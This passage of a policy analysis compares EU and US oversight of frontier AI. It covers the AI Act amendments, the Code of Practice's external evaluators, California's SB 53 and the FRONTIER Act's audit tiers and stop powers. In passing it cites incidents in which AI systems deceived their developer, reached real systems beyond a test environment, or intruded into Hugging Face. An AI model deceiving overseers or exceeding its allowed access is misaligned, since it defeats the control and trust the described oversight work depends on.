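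The Act treats biometric systems more strictly than critical infrastructure. A company that sells remote face recognition needs an outside assessment unless it has fully applied harmonized standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has requested and formally recognized. Grid tools don't need an outside assessment, even if the company selling them doesn't follow the standards. Lawmakers said they limited outside assessment because professional certifiers had little experience with AI outside product safety. The Commission can extend it to critical infrastructure without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object.

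The 2026 amendments offer a precedent for taking the choice of assessor away from the company being assessed, as the Gujarat trial did. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to an approved body, and the company pays. The arrangement doesn't cover grid tools, because they don't need an outside assessment.

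A provider might try to keep the grid tool out of the high-risk category by marketing it as an optimizer that saves money. Under the amendments, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and a system used solely for optimization or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A tool that can cut power to a hospital should therefore be high-risk however it is marketed. The provider makes that judgment first, and an authority would have to notice any mistake.

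### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties applies to the grid tool yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

The main reason for the delay was that the harmonized standards weren't ready. Without the delay, the law firm Cooley explains, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity (Data Protection Report, 2026), which means that authorities assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission had originally asked for the standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, didn't reach public consultation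 until that October. In July 2026, the European Union still gave late standards as a reason for changing the law.

Vague rules weaken self-assessment most. An outside assessor can draw on experience with other products, but a provider checking its own work has only the wording of the Act and its own view of what is appropriate.

The amendments also exempt products that reach the market before the high-risk duties take effect. If a provider sells one unit of its grid tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting those duties. The duties apply only once the provider changes the design significantly, or from August 2030 if the tool is meant for public authorities. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, has to reassess even an old plant periodically.

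The national authorities that will supervise grid tools are also behind schedule. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would serve as their single point of contact. The deadline was August 2025.

### A frontier model in the control room

The Act regulates frontier models themselves as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards, then assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation.

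If a grid operator buys access to such a model to summarize maintenance reports, that use is unlikely to be high-risk. If its engineers later connect the model to the control system and let it disconnect overloaded lines, the operator becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system because it has changed what the system is for. Once the duties apply, the operator will have to carry out the self-assessment.

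It would be badly placed to do so. The developer's evaluation might show that the model gives attackers little help, but it wouldn't show whether the model misreads a diagram of the grid. The operator can test the model on diagrams but can't see how it was trained. The amended Act tries to address this by requiring anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Authorities will be able to fine either side for failing to do so. Even developers that publish their models' weights for free have to comply.

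When a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the system's original provider must normally hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and allow testing. But the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may convert its system to high-risk use. A frontier company could include this prohibition in the terms for its chatbot or agent. A careful grid operator would then look for another supplier, but a careless one that used the system anyway would be legally responsible for it without being able to assess it properly.

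Supervision is also divided. The Commission's AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority supervises the grid tool, even when one company makes both. The law requires the two to cooperate. To avoid a gap like the one on the Cambrian line, they should decide in advance who checks how an update to the model affects the grid. If the developer changes the model, the tool's provider has to judge whether the change is large enough to require a new self-assessment, which it can do only if it knows about the change.

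### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act itself doesn't require frontier developers to use outside evaluators. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

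Under that chapter, signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies.

A company can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. This resembles the use of reference systems in European railway rules. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. A new flagship model will usually score higher on tests of dangerous skills, so this exception should mainly help with small updates.

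The other exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. Given the shortage of evaluators, that could happen often, especially in specialties such as biological weapons. An aircraft maker that couldn't find an inspector would have to wait, but the AI company only has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it judges for itself how much to allow.

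The Code is stronger on what happens after release. Signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow rules on responsible disclosure. Signatories must also report within two days any serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving their model. Each signatory sends the AI Office a report on a new model by the time of release, or a little later in some cases. The Office can object to the report, but the company doesn't have to wait for its consent before releasing the model.

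### Powers that are four months old

For a year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to correct problems. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When evaluating a model, the Commission can request access through the model's API or by deeper technical means, including source code, a right that METR does not have at Anthropic.

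The first known use came three weeks later. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers a "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that requests had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies (InternetUA, *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту*, 2026). Nothing made public so far suggests that the Commission has fined a frontier developer or ordered one to withdraw a model.

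After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a reporter asked on 11 September whether the Act gave the Commission any means to act. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the Union learned of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post. The power to recall a model is of limited use if the regulator learns of the danger from public reports. 高 reports that the Commission has since opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies. These may help more than another round of letters.

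Staffing is the obvious constraint. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegated unit was slightly larger, though it had only that unit to oversee. Virkkunen said that some models had become so powerful that they were getting harder to evaluate, and that testing them takes highly skilled people and enough time. The amended Act requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but its funding depends on the Union's ordinary budget.

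### Who defines the terms

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access won't fix the deeper weakness that the AI Office enforces definitions the companies largely write. Under the Code, each company is to set out and justify how it decides that a risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or what justification is good enough.

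One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of what GPT-6 Astra can do. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which could mean that it was unable to do it or merely unwilling. OpenAI chose to count refusals as successes, preferring to err on the side of overestimating the danger, and disclosed that choice. But another company could count refusals as failures, report a much lower score from the same behavior, and present the difference as a technical detail. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where companies make such judgments, and to require each company to explain what it decided at each one and why.

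The Commission has responded, so far as it has responded at all, by pointing to its powers. Regnier said it can assess models and demand that companies reduce risks, and it could in principle evaluate a model by methods of its own choosing. The Commission also has to judge whether the Code adequately covers the Act's obligations, and the 2026 amendments state that following the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so a signatory can still be in breach. None of this meets the objection, because a regulator with its own tests still needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable results, and the Commission hasn't drawn one. The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reported that President Ursula von der Leyen invited the frontier companies in September to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", which leaves the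 initiative largely with industry.

Martino Lena's list would be cheap and could start from documents that companies already publish. The AI Office could use it to see which company is consistently the most lenient and then challenge that company, though the Office would still need its own view of how lenient is too lenient.

### Hungary's proposal

Some governments want to go further. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. In October, Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of experts from the Union. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the team would be involved while companies were still developing and testing a model, assess its risks, and be able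 to slow or stop work it judged too dangerous. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, told reporters before a meeting of telecommunications ministers on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

The proposal would combine METR's position inside Anthropic with the legal authority that METR lacks. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, where the Commission's power to order products off the market is of little use. But the largest frontier developers are American and Chinese, and the Union can enforce its demands mainly by threatening their access to the European market. Placing six experts, the number METR has at Anthropic, at each of six companies would also take 36 people, as many as work in the AI Office's entire evaluation unit.

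## Audit laws and bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so the binding American rules come from the states. California passed the first such law, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. The state laws mainly require companies to disclose how they manage risk. The leading bill in Congress would also require the largest companies to hire outsiders to check that risk management.

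### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Lawfare (2025) called it the first state law aimed specifically at advanced AI. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. A developer that also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must:

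- publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, prevents theft of its models and responds to incidents, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
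- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one company's framework forbids releasing a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and another's sets the limit at a tenfold increase. Both companies comply if they publish their limits and keep to them. A company must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it decides how much they do.

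An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) describes SB 53 as its pared-down successor. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so the legislature must update any outdated definition itself.

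Supporters see the law as a way to gather evidence for stronger rules later, and *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents it that way. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) gave advice on implementing the law. It found that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state must also decide how detailed a company's framework has to be and which incident reports to prioritize.

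One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. California will have to draw on the same small group of experts to build its evaluation system.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 also covers safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reporting.

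### Three tiers of developer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of their June draft of a broader Great American AI Act, which *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) compared with the state laws. The July text sets up three tiers, and each carries the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

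| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework, registration, yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

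*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the Canary Institute's blog, estimates that about five companies are in the top tier. A developer must meet both financial tests to be included. One that spent $30 billion on AI in three years but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO, although a company spending so much more than it earns may be under the most pressure to release a model early.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which seems backwards. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would fall outside the law but be just as dangerous. Canary wants Congress to let the official lower the computing threshold instead.

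### The audit and the continuing assessment

The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The IVO assesses whether the framework, and the rest of the company's risk management, is good enough. If a framework promises a yearly test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks whether the company ran it, and the IVO judges whether once a year is enough. Separating the two jobs in law is useful because QinetiQ never settled which one it was doing on the Nimrod.

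Auditors would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records. They would report any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. The company would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

An IVO would have similar access and would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, whereas METR's reviews have gone through the company before publication. The company would have 14 days to answer the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the answer was adequate. If the IVO found that an earlier favorable conclusion no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days. It would also review models used only inside the company.

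The bill leaves the Under Secretary to decide by regulation when a company must take corrective action in response to the IVO's recommendations. The strength of the arrangement therefore depends on rules that nobody has written.

The conflict-of-interest rules are also uneven. For the yearly audit, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. For IVOs, which have the more important job, the bill mostly leaves the rules to the Under Secretary, who must write them within 180 days. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. But the company would still choose its IVO, and the bill sets no limit on how long the two could work together.

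IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. This goes further than the good-faith protection Brundage and colleagues proposed, because it would also cover careless IVOs. The developer would not get this immunity.

### What counts as catastrophic

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given help with a weapon that is not publicly available; committed, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

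The definition leaves out many serious accidents. Suppose a model that controls a power grid misreads a sensor and causes a blackout that kills 60 people. The model did not help with a weapon, intend harm or escape anyone's control, so the risk of that accident probably falls outside the definition. A million small frauds would also fall outside it, however large the total loss, because they are not a single incident. Congress may reasonably want to start with the worst dangers, but a favorable IVO report would not mean that a model is safe in general.

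An IVO would judge whether the company has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Drug regulators use a similar test, but the patient who takes a medicine gets most of its benefit and bears most of its risk. The people who profit from a frontier model may not be the people who would die in an attack.

The test could also excuse a company from taking cheap precautions. Imagine a model that brings $200 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is

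0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so the benefits outweigh it 20 to one. If a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk, it would prevent an expected $5 billion of losses a year. The British ALARP rule would require the safeguard. The American definition would not, because the model already passes without it, although the Under Secretary's minimum requirements could demand more.

### The power to stop a model

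The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, for up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day, and a willful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

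This power would cover every frontier developer, not only the top tier. But unlike British nuclear operators, AI companies wouldn't have to seek permission. They could carry on until an official had evidence of danger. The deception that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra might not have been enough evidence, because the Secretary would have had to connect it to a possible disaster on the scale the bill defines.

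"Imminent" is also vague. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending" without giving a probability, so a cautious Secretary could wait for near certainty and one who disliked a company could call a remote danger "present". The Secretary could also pick the officer who hears the company's objection, and the courts generally could not review a provisional order before a final one followed. The bill does limit political misuse by barring the president and every other federal official from restricting models on these grounds by any other route.

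The five questions from the opening section show how much the bill would add to California's law:

| Question | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Each company | Congress sets a broad test and the Under Secretary minimum requirements; the company writes its framework and the IVO proposes its methods |
| Who produces the evidence? | The company | The company, with the IVO's own assessment in the top tier |
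| Who checks it, and who pays them? | No compulsory outside check | An auditor, plus an IVO in the top tier, retained by the company |
| Who can stop the product? | Nobody under this law | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| How do accidents change the rules? | Companies report incidents, and the legislature can amend the law | Companies report incidents, and the Under Secretary can revise the regulations |

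The bill is weakest on accidents. It creates no investigator like RAIB. Canary objects that the Under Secretary could not demand documents after an incident and would depend on what the developer volunteers. This is largely right for developers below the top tier, but for those in the top tier the Under Secretary could order an extra IVO assessment and see the material behind it.

Canary also points out that the bill provides no money for the new office and the Secretary would appoint its head without Senate confirmation. It cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated computer attacks under an executive order. The government dissolved the board in January 2025, while the board was investigating a breach of American telephone networks.

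The bill also does not define "loss of control", one of the incidents that companies must report. Canary reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of a test environment. But Claude Mythos 5 reached real systems because of a configuration error, and Anthropic could argue that the model had never escaped. Congress should define the term in the bill, since these are the incidents a regulator could learn the most from before anyone is hurt.

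### A market in regulators

The IVO idea comes from regulatory markets, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators, which compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government withdraws the license of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

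Private organizations could help evaluate frontier models because they can hire faster than governments and pay more. Nobody yet knows the best way to do these evaluations, so several organizations trying different methods may learn more than one agency following its own manual.

But companies may prefer a lenient regulator to a good one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, so an agency that insisted on lower ratings could lose business to a rival. The American commission that investigated the crisis reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

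The FRONTIER Act's main answer is that an IVO loses its license if models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That is a sensible rule, but a weak deterrent when failures are rare. Suppose a lenient IVO approves a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that nothing happens for ten years is

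0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%,

so the IVO would probably keep its license and its client for a decade. A strict IVO could lose the client at the end of its contract. The Under Secretary could catch the lenient one earlier by having another IVO repeat its work, which the bill allows but doesn't require.

With so few clients, each IVO would depend heavily on every one. If three IVOs shared five companies, each would have fewer than two clients on average, and one client would provide about 60% of its income from this work. Auditors in other fields start to worry when one client's share reaches 10% or 15%. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the IVOs are still independent.

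Regulatory markets should work better where the government can measure the outcome. For example, it could license private regulators of driverless cars and revoke the licenses of those whose clients had too many crashes. For catastrophic AI risk, the better remedy would be for the Under Secretary to assign the IVOs, as the Gujarat trial did with auditors. That would end most of the competition, but five customers would not support much of a market anyway.

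### What the AI companies have asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI regulation modeled on the FAA. Anthropic has also proposed a policy framework. The FAA model implies certification before release, which the FRONTIER Act does not require. An AI regulator that copied the FAA would still need detailed standards to certify against, and it might delegate checks to AI developers' staff, as the FAA does with manufacturers' staff.

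The bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was very different from that approach. The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

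Both bills put the burden of proof on the government, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Requiring the government to go to court first would protect companies from an official with a grudge, which is a reasonable concern, but the model would keep running while the government explained a technical danger to a judge. Without licensing for evaluators, a company could hire one that no authority had found competent.

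OpenAI has supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. This support helps the bill's sponsors but commits the company to little while the text is still changing.

### Overriding the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for the AI systems they buy.

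There is a good case for one national rule, because different definitions and deadlines in three states create work that makes nobody safer. The sponsors also narrowed the bill's preemption of state laws after criticism. The June draft would have overridden a broader range of state laws, but for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version overrides a narrower range, but its preemption never expires. AVERI welcomed the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though its support for the auditing rules is unsurprising because it is a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing.

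The timing is a bigger problem than the scope. The override would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and complete their first audit, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its own rules months before federal ones replaced them. Canary adds that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, the ban on state laws could remain in force. Congress could fix both problems by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement is working.

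The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, although ARI objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Unlike the June draft, the bill would not protect employees who report incidents from being fired.

States are considering more rules. The Massachusetts Senate has proposed an evaluation clause. The federal bill would override the clause if it would require developers to submit to outside evaluation for catastrophic risks, but Massachusetts could still require evaluations of systems it buys. California's proposed Assure Act would place outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).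 The July federal text would probably block the act's audit requirement too. If so, Congress would stop California from trying mandatory embedded auditors before anyone knows whether they work better than IVOs.

### Cost and immature tests

The audit fees themselves would be modest. A developer at the bottom of the top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If an IVO charged $5 million a year, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of several million for the deepest audits, that would be

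$5 million / $3.3 billion ≈ 0.15%

of the company's AI spending. Staff time, extra security and delayed releases could cost much more. But small companies would be exempt from the audits unless they had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so the burden on start-ups is a weak objection to this particular bill.

The worry about writing immature tests into law is more serious. The bill names no benchmarks, which is wise because experts find that many don't measure what they are meant to. Each IVO would submit a plan listing its tests and explaining how it would keep them up to date, and it could lose its license if its methods became obsolete. It could also lose its license for departing from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work, so a cautious IVO might keep running an old test because the government had approved it. The Under Secretary could reduce that danger by approving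 the questions an IVO must answer and letting the IVO change its tests.

Read more strictly, the standard requires a promise that no evaluator can honestly make today. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find every part of the applicant's plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Companies don't have to hire an IVO until the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for a client, and they then have up to a year to do so. If nobody qualified, continuing assessment would never start. More likely, the Under Secretary would accept something less than assurance, and the license would be a stronger endorsement than the science supports.

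### Where each measure stands

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, under revision, not passed |
| FAA-style regulator | A proposal by Anthropic's chief executive |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated in Congress; the company has promised to rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" |
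| Massachusetts evaluation clause | A state Senate proposal |
| California's Assure Act | A proposed bill |

The FRONTIER Act has little time left to pass. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which members would have to reintroduce the bill. In August, one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September, adding language on containing models after the incident with OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service.
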